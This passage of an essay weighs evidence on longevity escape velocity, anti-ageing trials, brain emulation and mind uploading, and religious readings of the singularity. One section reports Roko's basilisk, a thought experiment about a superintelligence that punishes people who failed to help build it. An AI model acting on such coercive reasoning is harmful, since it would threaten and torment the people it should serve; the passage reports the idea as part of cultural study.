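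For example, suppose a person's yearly risk of death is 1 per cent at age 60. Without medical progress, the risk reaches about 17 per cent at 90. If death rates fall by 2 per cent a year, the risk reaches 9.5 per cent at 90. If they fall by 10 per cent a year, the risk stays just below 1 per cent. A constant risk of 1 per cent gives an average of 100 more years of life, so a typical lifespan of 1,000 years would need a risk about ten times lower.

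De Grey argues that the first treatments don't have to achieve this alone. A 30 per cent increase in healthy lifespan would give the first patients about 20 more years, during which researchers could develop treatments that add another 30 per cent. The argument depends on each generation of treatments arriving before the previous one wears off, which gets harder to assume as patients get older. Researchers have never studied a 140-year-old, so they don't know what goes wrong at that age. De Grey expects them to anticipate such problems, but gives no evidence that they could.

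### Where the extra years came from

S. Jay Olshansky, a demographer at the University of Illinois at Chicago, has argued since 1990 that gains in life expectancy must slow. At a webinar held by AFAR, an American charity that supports research on ageing, he said he had calculated how far death rates would have to fall for life expectancy to reach a given level, and had concluded that its practical limit was about 85 years (88 for women and 82 for men).

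In 2024 Olshansky and three colleagues tested this in the journal *Nature Aging*, with data from 1990 to 2019 for the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, plus Hong Kong and the United States. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the life-extension advocacy site Lifespan.io, summarises the results. Gains in life expectancy had slowed markedly since 1990. At current death rates, about 5.1 per cent of girls and 1.8 per cent of boys would reach 100. Raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require a 20 per cent cut in deaths from all causes. The team defined "radical life extension" as a gain of about 0.3 years in life expectancy per year, and called it implausible in this century unless somebody can slow ageing.

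Those figures combine the death rates of a single calendar year. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) instead follows people born in the same year through their lives, in 23 rich countries. In the best-performing countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. Had that continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. For people born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods give gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, which is 37 to 52 per cent slower, and no birth year in that range is forecast to reach an average of 100.

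The forecasts may be somewhat too low. Andrade and colleagues applied five of the methods to people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are largely known, and some methods predicted lifespans that were too short. In the best-performing countries, the average error was between 13 and 79 per cent of the gap caused by the slowdown, depending on the method.

The slowdown is weak evidence about whether anyone can reverse ageing. In Switzerland, which the study examines in detail, 54 per cent of it comes from smaller gains in survival before the age of five and another 16 per cent from smaller gains between five and 20. So few children now die that saving the rest would add very little to life expectancy. Andrew Scott, an economist who took part in the AFAR webinar, compared life expectancy to a telescope whose first segments are already fully extended.

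A more serious problem for de Grey is how little the last segment has ever changed. For the Swiss born between 1900 and 1938, lower death rates after 60 added 0.11 years of life expectancy per birth year. For the younger group, the figure is 0.21 even if death rates fall twice as fast as forecast. These figures compare people born a year apart, which isn't quite the same as the yearly gain to one ageing person, but both are so far below one that the difference hardly matters. The 0.2 column in the table above is therefore closer to the optimistic end of current trends than to the middle.

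Life expectancy shows no sign yet of a hard ceiling, though. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, examined 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Average gains roughly halved, to 55 days a year for men and 35 for women. Gains fell less in the tenth of regions where people live longest, to 77 and 44 days a year in the 2010s, when the record for men rose by 96 days a year, faster than before. Bonnet and colleagues link the slowdown mostly to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which increased in large parts of Germany and France. This looks more like a failure to prevent ordinary disease than a biological limit. But even 96 days is only about a quarter of the yearly gain that escape velocity requires.

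De Grey replied to Olshansky that everyone already knew large gains would need a breakthrough against ageing, and that the paper gives no basis for calling one implausible. The biologist William Mair makes a similar point in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). Nobody introduced a treatment intended to slow ageing between 1990 and 2019, so the data can't show what one would do. This is right, and Olshansky's team concede it when they write that the limits "are not brick walls". Olshansky has a bet with the biologist Steven Austad, who said in 2000 that the first person to reach 150 had already been born. Both agree that Austad can win only if there is a breakthrough, probably by mid-century.

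The demographic evidence rules out one popular argument for longevity escape velocity, that it will arrive because life expectancy has always gone up. The case for it therefore has to rest on how new treatments perform in animals and patients.

### Mice, and three patients

Biologists can lengthen the lives of animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, a 2025 essay, notes that silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm. Mice that eat 20 or 30 per cent less than they would like also live longer and get cancer and heart disease later. In 2009 three American laboratories reported that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of male mice by 9 per cent and of females by 14 per cent, although treatment began only when the mice were about 20 months old.

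De Grey himself gave a good reason not to apply these percentages to people. He thinks animals evolved to live longer when food is short so that they can outlast a famine, and famines last about as long for a human as for a mouse. A restricted diet that gives a mouse an extra year lengthens its life by a third, but an equivalent diet, or a drug that imitates one, might give a person little more than a year.

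Killing senescent cells is closer to the SENS approach. In 2018 researchers gave old mice two drugs that kill these cells, dasatinib and quercetin, and the mice lived 36 per cent longer from the start of treatment. The evidence in people is much weaker. A 2019 pilot study gave the same drugs to 14 patients with a fatal lung disease for three weeks, mainly to find out whether a larger trial was practical. The patients could walk further afterwards, but there was no placebo group. In 2020 the company Unity Biotechnology reported that another drug of this type had relieved knee pain no better than a placebo. Neither study was designed to measure lifespan.

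In 2004, de Grey challenged researchers to treble the remaining life of mice from a long-lived strain, starting treatment only after the mice had lived two-thirds of their normal span. A mouse that would normally die at three would be treated from age two and live to five. He gave this a high probability within ten years if the field received about $100 million a year. Nobody had done it by 2014, but his programme hadn't received that money either, so the forecast was never fairly tested. Still, 36 per cent is far below the 200 per cent increase in remaining life he asked for.

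Partial reprogramming is the treatment that has attracted the most attention since then. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that turn adult cells back into cells like those of an embryo. Switching on some of these genes briefly seems to make an old cell behave like a younger one of the same type. In 2024 a company reported that three of the genes had doubled the remaining life of very old mice. The mice would otherwise have lived only about nine more weeks, so the treatment added less than ten weeks.

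The first human trial began in June 2026. The Boston company Life Biosciences is using a virus to carry the three genes into the eyes of people with glaucoma, which destroys the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain (Ledford, *World-first*, 2026). The genes work only while the patient takes an antibiotic, so doctors can switch them off. The company left out Yamanaka's fourth gene because of its links to cancer (Refractor, *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial*). The trial is to include about 18 people, some with another disease of the optic nerve. It measures safety, how well patients tolerate the treatment, and their eyesight.

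The company presented its first results in October, and they were encouraging but limited. Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, reports that the treatment appeared safe in three patients and that two showed early signs of better vision. According to Inc. Russia, there were no serious adverse events in the first 56 days, and in each of those two patients sensitivity to light improved by more than 4 decibels in at least 28 per cent of the points tested. Scores on such tests vary considerably between sittings, so results from two patients can't show that the nerve cells have recovered. Fifty-six days is also too short to rule out cancer, the main fear about reprogramming.

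Even complete success would produce only a treatment for an eye disease. The company says it is not currently trying to rejuvenate the whole body, and the eye is a good place to start partly because a mistake there is unlikely to kill anyone. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, a 2025 article with a cancer biologist among its authors, doubts that reprogramming or any other prominent proposal will let people live as long as they like, because it is so hard to interfere with ageing in one part of the body without harming another.

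The trial is also relevant to the argument between Estep and de Grey. David Sinclair, a co-founder of the company, believes that ageing comes largely from changes in which genes are active. De Grey left these changes off his list of damage except where they cause cancer. If reprogramming works, it will support de Grey's belief that medicine can reverse some ageing, but weaken his claim to know all the kinds of damage that need repair.

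### What AI could speed up

Kurzweil expects AI to solve these problems quickly, partly by testing drugs on simulated patients. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and that this might double the human lifespan to about 150. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that AI might help end all disease within a decade or so.

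To support his case, Amodei noted that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. This is his weakest argument, because much of that increase came from preventing child deaths, a gain that can't be repeated. His claim about the speed of research is stronger. AI can search for drug targets, design molecules and genes, read the existing literature and plan experiments, and it may do all of this many times faster than people. Robots can run more experiments on cells at once. If a treatment takes five years to discover and ten to test, reducing the discovery time to zero would cut the total from 15 years to ten. AI can also propose many more candidates, and perhaps better ones.

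The ten years of testing are harder to shorten. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate of 60-year-olds from 1 per cent a year to 0.8 per cent. In a trial with 10,000 people taking the drug and 10,000 taking a placebo, about 80 people on the drug and 100 on the placebo would die in the first year, a difference that could easily be chance. After five years the totals would be about 400 and 500, which is convincing. A trial with 50,000 people in each group would reach about the same totals in one year, so spending more on a larger trial can shorten the wait.

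Better drugs would help even more. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and the arithmetic supports him. If a drug cut deaths by 80 per cent, a trial with 2,000 people in each group would probably show it within a year, with about four deaths in the treated group and 20 in the other. If AI finds treatments that effective, testing could be much faster than it is now.

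But a one-year trial can't show whether a treatment's benefits last the 20 years or so that de Grey's plan needs, and it can't rule out tumours caused by reprogramming, which might take many years to appear. Adding patients or computers doesn't shorten the wait. Simulated patients don't shorten it either, at least at first, because a simulation of how people respond to a new treatment has to be checked against people who have had it.

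Researchers hope to shorten trials of anti-ageing drugs by measuring "biological age", an estimate from blood or other samples of how far a person has aged. They can use stored samples from people who have since died to test whether such a measure predicts death, but not whether a drug that lowers the measure also postpones death, because those people never took the drug. At least one long trial would have to show that it does before shorter trials could rely on the measure.

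People could still reach escape velocity if each generation of treatments gave them 20 more years, because ten years of testing would leave enough time for the next. They could also take treatments before the trials finish, at their own risk. The testing time is a much bigger problem for Kurzweil's expectation that the most diligent will reach escape velocity around 2030. A treatment that adds a year of life per year by then would already have to be well into human trials, but reports from the most advanced attempt to rejuvenate human cells covered three patients as of October 2026. His date for largely overcoming ageing, the end of the 2030s, is harder to rule out. If human-level AI arrived in 2029, immediately designed a treatment and got it right the first time, ten years of testing would end in 2039.

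## Evidence from neuroscience on mind uploading

Someone who expects to die before medicine can repair ageing might still hope to live on in a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, gave the first full account of what this would take, after a workshop in Oxford the year before. In outline, scientists would have to:

1. preserve the brain before its fine structure decays;
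2. image it and trace every neuron and connection;
3. work out how each cell and connection behaves;
4. run the resulting model on a computer, with a simulated body and surroundings;
5. check the model against the original.

Mind uploading requires an emulation, which works the way the brain works, rather than a simulation, which only has to produce similar behaviour by any means. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would contain the person's memory of the event, if they had one.

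Sandberg and Bostrom think engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. If they had a list of its parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, the right behaviour should follow. This partly answers Allen and Greaves, who expected the difficulty of understanding the brain to slow progress. But it assumes that the finest details can be left out. A programmer can copy what an old computer does without modelling the currents in its circuits, because small variations in current don't change the logic. Turbulent water can't be simplified this way, because small eddies affect large ones. If brains are like turbulent water in this respect, emulation may be impossible.

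The level of detail also determines how much computing power an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom used a faster and a slower trend in the price of computing to estimate when $1 million would buy a computer fast enough to emulate a human brain.

| What the model has to include | Faster trend | Slower trend |
|---|---|---|
| When each neuron fires | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each small part of a neuron | 2033 | 2068 |
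| Chemistry of each part as well | 2044 | 2087 |
| Every single molecule | 2111 | 2201 |

Most participants at the workshop expected the answer to lie in the first three rows. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the second row is enough. On the slower trend, this holds only for a project that spends about a billion dollars, which brings the date forward from 2068 to 2049. These dates, like Moravec's, are for when the hardware would be available.

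In 2008 computing power looked like one of the likeliest obstacles to mind uploading. By 2025 a single graphics chip was fast enough to run a simple model of a mouse brain in real time, although it had too little memory to hold one. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider the lack of data about real brains a more fundamental limit than computing power. The falling price of computing, the best-supported part of Kurzweil's forecast, therefore mostly helps with a step that was already getting easier.

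### Preserving and mapping a brain

Long-term memories seem to survive when the brain's activity stops. *Structural brain preservation* cites operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain shows no electrical activity, with little effect on memory or personality. This suggests that the memories are in the brain's structure, which chemicals or cold might preserve. Worms have also kept a learned behaviour after scientists froze and revived them. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, whose authors include the scientist behind that experiment, acknowledges that nobody has independently repeated it.

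To map a preserved brain, technicians cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The first complete map, of the worm *C. elegans*, took 15 years and appeared in 1986. The team traced the neurons by hand. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Correcting the software's tracing took 33 person-years.

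| Animal | Neurons | Best wiring map by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Whole nervous system, in about ten versions |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, and one complete central nervous system |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre with 120,000 neurons, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre with 16,000 cells, 0.00007% of the brain |

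Even the small human sample is mostly unchecked, since people have fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of its neurons. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse.

Mapping has become much cheaper, though. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the worm to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, says he thinks newer methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. At that rate, about $1.40 per neuron, a human brain would cost about $120 billion. A large country could afford this, but the estimate is untested because nobody has yet mapped even 1 per cent of a mouse brain.

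Mapping a preserved brain goes faster with more equipment, unlike a long trial of an anti-ageing treatment. The brain doesn't change while technicians image it, so twice as many microscopes can do the job in about half the time.

### From a map to a working brain

A wiring map shows which neurons connect and how many contacts they have, but little about how strongly one affects another. Biologists tested this in the worm C. elegans by activating neurons with light and recording the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without passing through a connection.

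One way to fill the gap is to record activity in the living brain, but nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. The best attempts cover about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of the worm's neurons. In mice the limit is about 1 per cent, because light scatters in deeper tissue, and in people a single probe records around a hundred neurons during surgery. To upload a human, engineers would therefore have to infer the behaviour of nearly every cell from its structure. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved problem and recommend working out the rules for it in small animals first.

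Research on the fruit fly gives some reason for optimism. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons in which each neuron adds up its inputs, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and resets. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of contacts by a single value for the whole brain, chosen so that stimulating the sugar sensors would activate the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, points out that every neuron also has the same threshold, since nobody can measure the threshold of each one. With these settings, the model got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right.

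This result from such a crude model suggests that the wiring contains much of what matters for a reflex. But the model's neurons don't fire until somebody stimulates them, and its connections never change, so it can't learn. It also reproduces behaviour that flies have in common. People who want to be uploaded care most about what is unique to them, such as their memories, and the model has not been tested on anything of that kind.

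In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. It had connected a brain model based on Shiu's to a virtual body, which walked, groomed itself and ate. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the company published the code for the brain but not for the new part, its connection to the body. Outsiders therefore had difficulty judging how much of the behaviour came from the brain's wiring. The company plans to emulate a mouse within two years, which seems very optimistic because no complete map of a mouse brain exists.

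More demonstrations followed in September, after a research institute released a map of the male fly's nervous system. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined them and found that most did not run the full loop from the senses to movement. The virtual fly that seemed to play Beat Saber, a virtual-reality game, was trained on one music track, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly.

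The roundworm C. elegans is the best evidence that a wiring map is not enough to emulate a brain. Scientists have had the worm's map for forty years but still have not emulated it. One of the most advanced models, BAAIWorm, covers 136 of the roughly 300 neurons and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards a chemical. Supporters can fairly answer that tools for recording and stimulating many worm neurons are recent, and that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. More money and better tools would probably help a lot, but researchers would still have to explain why up to half the connections can differ between two worms of the same age, and whether those differences matter.

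Earlier projects tried to model mammal brains without first mapping their connections. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, eventually modelled 4.2 million neurons of a rat's cortex. It used software to estimate which cells were connected from their shapes and positions. The European Union's Human Brain Project had related goals and about €1 billion in funding. Several of the original goals proved harder to reach than expected, according to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025. The rat model produced realistic activity, but many different settings of a model can produce similar activity. This matters for uploading because two models might pass the same general tests but have different memories.

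Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a better test, in which researchers train an animal, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation responds as the animal had learned to. Success in a mouse would be much stronger evidence for uploading than any of the fly demonstrations.

### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked neuroscientists whether such a test could ever succeed. Between August and October 2024 they received answers from 312 people. Of these, 33 had written work related to the physical basis of memory and 279 came from a conference on computational neuroscience. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections, rather than of finer molecular details.

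The respondents were less sure that anyone could recover a memory from a preserved brain. They gave a median probability of 41 per cent that a perfectly preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The answers formed two groups, one around 10 per cent and the other around 75, so few respondents gave an answer near the median. The median probability that an emulation would reproduce the original's long-term memories was 40 per cent if scientists had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62 per cent if they had also recorded the individual's own brain cells.

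These figures are for a flawlessly preserved brain. A brain starts to deteriorate once its blood supply stops, so the chances must be lower for someone who dies in an ordinary hospital and enters cryonic storage later.

The survey also asked when an emulation of at least one worm, mouse and human would exist. These are the median answers:

| Species | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
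|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Kurzweil expects people to start backing up their minds in the mid-2040s, which is when the median neuroscientist in the survey expects the first worm to be uploaded. The median date for humans is 2125, 80 years later than Kurzweil's. That date is imprecise because respondents had to pick from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125, but anyone who rounded to the nearest option and chose 2125 had a date of 2110 or later in mind. A straight line between the dates for a 10 and a 50 per cent chance gives a chance of roughly 30 per cent by 2100. So the survey doesn't rule out uploading this century, but it gives almost no support to the 2040s.

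Kurzweil also promises more than the survey asked about. A single emulation, made from a dead brain at enormous expense, would count as success in the survey. A backup service for living people would need to scan a brain without destroying it, and every current method that can trace all of a brain's connections begins by slicing it up.

The neuroscientists' dates may be too late. They answered in 2024, and AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected. AI already traces neurons, and it might learn to predict a cell's behaviour from its structure. People who work on emulation also give earlier dates. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away", and Schons thinks his readers may live to see one. Emulation researchers know the methods better than most neuroscientists, but like specialists in human-level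 AI, they are self-selected.

The sample may also be biased towards optimism. Only 7 per cent of the conference group and 12 per cent of the memory researchers replied, and Kendziorra works at a foundation that studies the preservation of people for later revival. However, the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it probably didn't especially attract uploading enthusiasts.

### Whether the copy would be the same person

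If all five steps succeeded, it would still be unclear whether anyone had survived. Sandberg and Bostrom list personal identity among their criteria for success but leave the question to philosophers. Kurzweil and many other transhumanists are patternists, who believe that a person is a pattern of information. They argue that the body constantly replaces its material, and nobody thinks people stop existing as a result, so a person could also continue to exist if the pattern were preserved in a computer.

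The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who also connects the appeal of uploading with the fear of death, objects that a copy is not the original. If a technician ran the scan of a woman called Anna on one computer in London and another in Tokyo, both copies would have Anna's pattern. If having that pattern is enough to be Anna, then both copies are Anna, so they must be the same person as each other. But they aren't, since one can watch a film while the other is switched off.

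A patternist could add a rule that Anna survives only if there is exactly one copy. This rule is hard to believe because whether the London copy is Anna would then depend on what somebody does in Tokyo, and deleting the Tokyo copy would bring her back to life.

The better reply is that continuity of pattern is enough, whether or not it amounts to strict identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in the 1980s that what matters in survival is the continuation of a person's memories, character and intentions, which can branch. On this view Anna has two futures, each as good as ordinary survival. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for this by counting an emulation as a success if it is either the same person or a "surviving continuer".

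This answers the logical objection, but it may not comfort Anna. Imagine a scanner that leaves her unharmed. She goes home and continues to age while her copy lives in the computer. When she later falls ill, she seems to have every reason to fear death, however well the copy is doing. A scanner that destroys her brain produces the same copy, so it's unclear why it should save her when the harmless one doesn't. A patternist can answer that the Anna who falls ill loses only what has happened since the scan, much as someone with amnesia might lose a few years. The two sides disagree about whether that is a small loss or death.

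The Extropians wanted to avoid this problem by replacing neurons gradually. But nobody can build the machines this would require, and research on wiring maps does not aim to develop them. Once the replacement was complete, someone could still copy the artificial brain, which would recreate the problem of the two Annas.

Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher in cybernetics, holds that identity depends on the body. If he is right, copying a brain would not be enough to preserve a person. Part of this is a scientific question, because hormones and signals from the organs affect mood and thought. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether a faithful emulation needs the whole body. If it does, engineers could try to simulate the body too, which Sandberg and Bostrom expected to be easier than simulating the brain. But if a person's identity requires their own living body, no simulation could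 preserve it. That stronger claim seems doubtful, because people remain themselves after amputations and organ transplants, although they never lose the whole body at once.

A person may also not survive uploading because the computer model may not be conscious. *Biostasis* describes a dispute over whether reproducing the brain's computations is enough to produce first-person experience, or whether the hardware must also have the same physical pattern of cause and effect as a brain. If the hardware matters, a model of Anna's brain on an ordinary computer might behave just like her without feeling anything.

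For someone who wants to avoid death, uploading is useful only if the copy would be the same person. Someone who only wants their knowledge or unfinished work to continue needs just a good enough copy. No test of the copy can settle whether it is the same person, because it would remember choosing to be uploaded and would say it had survived either way. A dying person might still reasonably try uploading, having little to lose, but a healthy person who agreed to a destructive scan would lose their remaining years if the copy were not them.

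## Readings of the singularity as a promise of immortality

The hope that a person will live on in a computer after the body dies closely resembles the older hope that the soul will live on in heaven. Scholars of religion, anthropologists and philosophers have examined this likeness by reading the forecasters' books and spending time with people who believe the forecasts. Most of these scholars leave aside whether the forecasts are right. Some also try to explain why people believe them, but the likeness alone is not enough to explain that.

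### Moravec and Kurzweil beside the Book of Revelation

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Geraci (2010) compares four popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as Revelation, 1 Enoch and the letters of Paul. He calls the modern genre "Apocalyptic AI".

| Feature | Ancient writings | Moravec and Kurzweil |
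|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies make people slow to learn, forgetful and short-lived |
| What brings the change | God | Evolution, continued by technology |
| How certain and how soon | Part of God's plan, and imminent | Inevitable, and within decades |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual world of superhuman minds |
| The new body | Glorified and angelic | Robotic at first, then virtual |
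| The dead | God raises them | Future minds simulate them in full detail |

Some of the parallels appear in the writers' own words. Kurzweil has described his work as a "spiritual quest" and written about the need for a new religion. Moravec thought the worst thing about a person's death was the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". Geraci finds that nearly all writers in the genre reject the God of the Bible but borrow the Bible's themes of salvation, which give their books cultural authority.

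The fit is worse elsewhere. Ancient writers promised that God would defeat the wicked and reward the righteous, but in Kurzweil's future nobody has to deserve a long life. An uploaded mind also lasts only as long as somebody maintains the computer. Geraci himself notes that Kevin Warwick, a British engineer he counts among these authors, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. De Grey hardly fits the table, since repairing the body involves no new world or resurrection.

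Similarities to prophecy are also easy to find in forecasts that turn out to be right. In 1801 Edward Jenner predicted that vaccination would annihilate smallpox. He described an ancient scourge, a discovery that would end it and a coming world without it, and he thought the outcome was certain. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977.

Cole-Turner, in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, compares Kurzweil with the American evangelical writer Hal Lindsey, who claimed that the events he forecast would occur within a generation. Both promised their readers a total change that many could expect to see, though Lindsey based his timetable on scripture and Kurzweil on the price of computing. The comparison helps explain why readers liked both authors, but it gives little reason to accept or reject Kurzweil's inference.

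Geraci's best evidence that religion shapes these ideas comes from Japan, where robots have a different place in religious life. Followers of Shinto, the native religion, see sacred power in natural and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests often performed rituals for industrial robots when factories introduced them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, though he said no one could be sure that a robot would ever become conscious. Popular books on Japanese robotics describe machines as companions in this world, and Geraci doesn't find in these books the Western story of leaving the body behind.

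Geraci compares only two cultures, using examples he chose, but the comparison is still relevant to whether fear of death explains belief in uploading. People in Japan presumably fear death about as much as people in California, so if that fear were enough to produce the belief, the belief should be about as prominent in Japanese writing on robots.

### Whether transhumanism is a religion

Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, accepts that whether transhumanism is a religion depends on how one defines religion. Scholars typically look for some of several features, including supernatural beings, ritual, prayer, a moral code, and a worldview with a community that lives by it. Transhumanism has the worldview, along with authoritative texts, leaders and an account of where history is going. It has no gods in the usual sense, and Tirosh-Samuelson expects it to develop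 rituals only later. She concludes that it functions as a secularised religion whose followers rely on technology where other believers rely on prayer and moral discipline.

Tirosh-Samuelson separates two strands of transhumanism. The first is concerned with improving people's bodies and minds in the present, including by extending life, and she calls it straightforwardly secular. She finds the second, which is concerned with future immortality in computers, full of religious themes. Her conclusion that transhumanism as a whole functions as a religion therefore seems too broad, and it fits Kurzweil much better than de Grey.

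Mareš (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, prefers the word "myth", by which he means a story that gives people a sense of something beyond ordinary life, whether or not it is true. He finds four motifs in the story of the singularity:

1. a prophecy that it will come;
2. an identity crisis, as humans lose their special position;
3. a threshold period in which people are no longer what they were and not yet what they will become;
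4. salvation, as they pass into a posthuman existence.

Mareš also describes an "AI paradise" and a "cyber-apocalypse" as opposite versions of one myth that make each other more persuasive. The same few people have often told both versions. Yudkowsky, for example, wrote in 1996 that reaching the singularity was the "interim meaning of life", and in 2025 he co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

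But Mareš's motifs also fit Marx's forecast of a workers' revolution, which promised nobody an escape from death. Tirosh-Samuelson makes a similar comparison between communism and Julian Huxley's "religion without revelation". If the category is wide enough to include communism, putting the singularity in it doesn't show that believers want to live forever. Geraci and Robinson avoid this problem by tying the label directly to immortality. They write that entrepreneurs and scientists who advocate a future of immortal uploaded minds "have engaged in religious work". This makes such advocacy religious by definition, so the label isn't evidence of the advocates' motives.

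Mareš writes that how the story shapes expectations matters more to him than whether the singularity will occur. This is a reasonable approach for someone who studies culture, but it is harder to follow than it sounds, and he departs from it when he calls Vinge's thirty-year forecast "remarkably prescient" because of ChatGPT.

### What fieldwork adds

Farman, the anthropologist who traced the movement's history, argues that calling transhumanism a religion misses what is new about it. His book *On Not Dying* (2020) is about "immortalists", people who believe that technology can extend their lives indefinitely. According to Bookmate's *An ethnographic exploration of technoscientific immortality*, he traces their hopes to tensions within secular thought. Secular people are expected to accept death while trying to extend life. They believe that the future is open but their own is finite, and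 that their lives have meaning in a universe that has none. On this account, immortalists are taking a common secular problem unusually far, more than they are restating Christian beliefs.

In *Biopolitics In Extremis*, Langford describes Farman's book as more an analysis of secular views of death than an ethnography of cryonics. Farman concentrates on the philosophical stakes and doesn't investigate daily practice at the facilities that freeze human remains. His book is therefore better evidence of what immortalist ideas imply than of how any particular person came to hold them.

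Russian transhumanism has a documented religious source. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), an Orthodox Christian ascetic, taught that humanity should unite in the common task of raising the dead by scientific means. Tirosh-Samuelson reports that the Russian Transhumanist Association, founded in 2003, adopted his view in its declaration. In *Freeze, die, come to life*, Bernstein (2015) studied Russian transhumanists who practise cryonics and plan robotic bodies for transferred minds. They disagree about religion and are in conflict with the Orthodox Church. Farman adds that Bernstein found them more concerned with family and the collective than the individualists of the American movement, which roughly fits Fedorov's call for a common task.

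In 2016 an anthropologist attended a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university. There were 50 or 60 people there, most of them young men. One speaker said that there was a strong ethical imperative to end unpleasant experiences in all sentient beings, and that writing journal articles about it was not enough. When the anthropologist suggested that the group's search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like talk about God, the members strongly denied it.

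The same anthropologist also studied Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, especially a thought experiment that a member called Roko posted in 2010. Roko imagined a future superintelligence that wants to end suffering and therefore to have existed as early as possible. To give people a reason to hurry, it would punish everyone who had known that it might exist and had not helped to build it. It could simulate people who had died, so the punishment might never end. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea and wrote that it had caused psychological damage to at least some readers. Some members said they had heard about a God like that in Sunday school, and others recognised the idea as a version of Pascal's wager.

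In a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers, 84 per cent of those who answered the question about religion held no religious views, but only 30 per cent came from non-religious families. Most of the non-religious readers had probably heard of an afterlife at home.

Roko's story is hard to reconcile with the view that people believe in uploading because it comforts them. In the story, the technology Kurzweil hopes for makes survival after death the worst thing that could happen. A defender of the comfort theory could answer that Christians have also believed in hell, or that even torment is not extinction. The anthropologist treats the hope at the conference and the despair on the website as results of the same anxiety. That may be right, but if hope and dread both count as signs of anxiety, it is hard to think of anything a believer could say that would count against this explanation.

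### Fear, inheritance and ordinary wishes

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot explains belief in the singularity with terror management theory, a psychological theory that awareness of death leads people to hold beliefs that promise survival. That survival can be literal, as in heaven, or symbolic, as when someone hopes that their book or country will outlast them. Proudfoot argues that the promises of Kurzweil, Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler, who expects future computers to resurrect the dead, closely match those of religion. Believers in both would then have the same motive. She adds that this disproves neither the singularity hypothesis nor the claims of religion.

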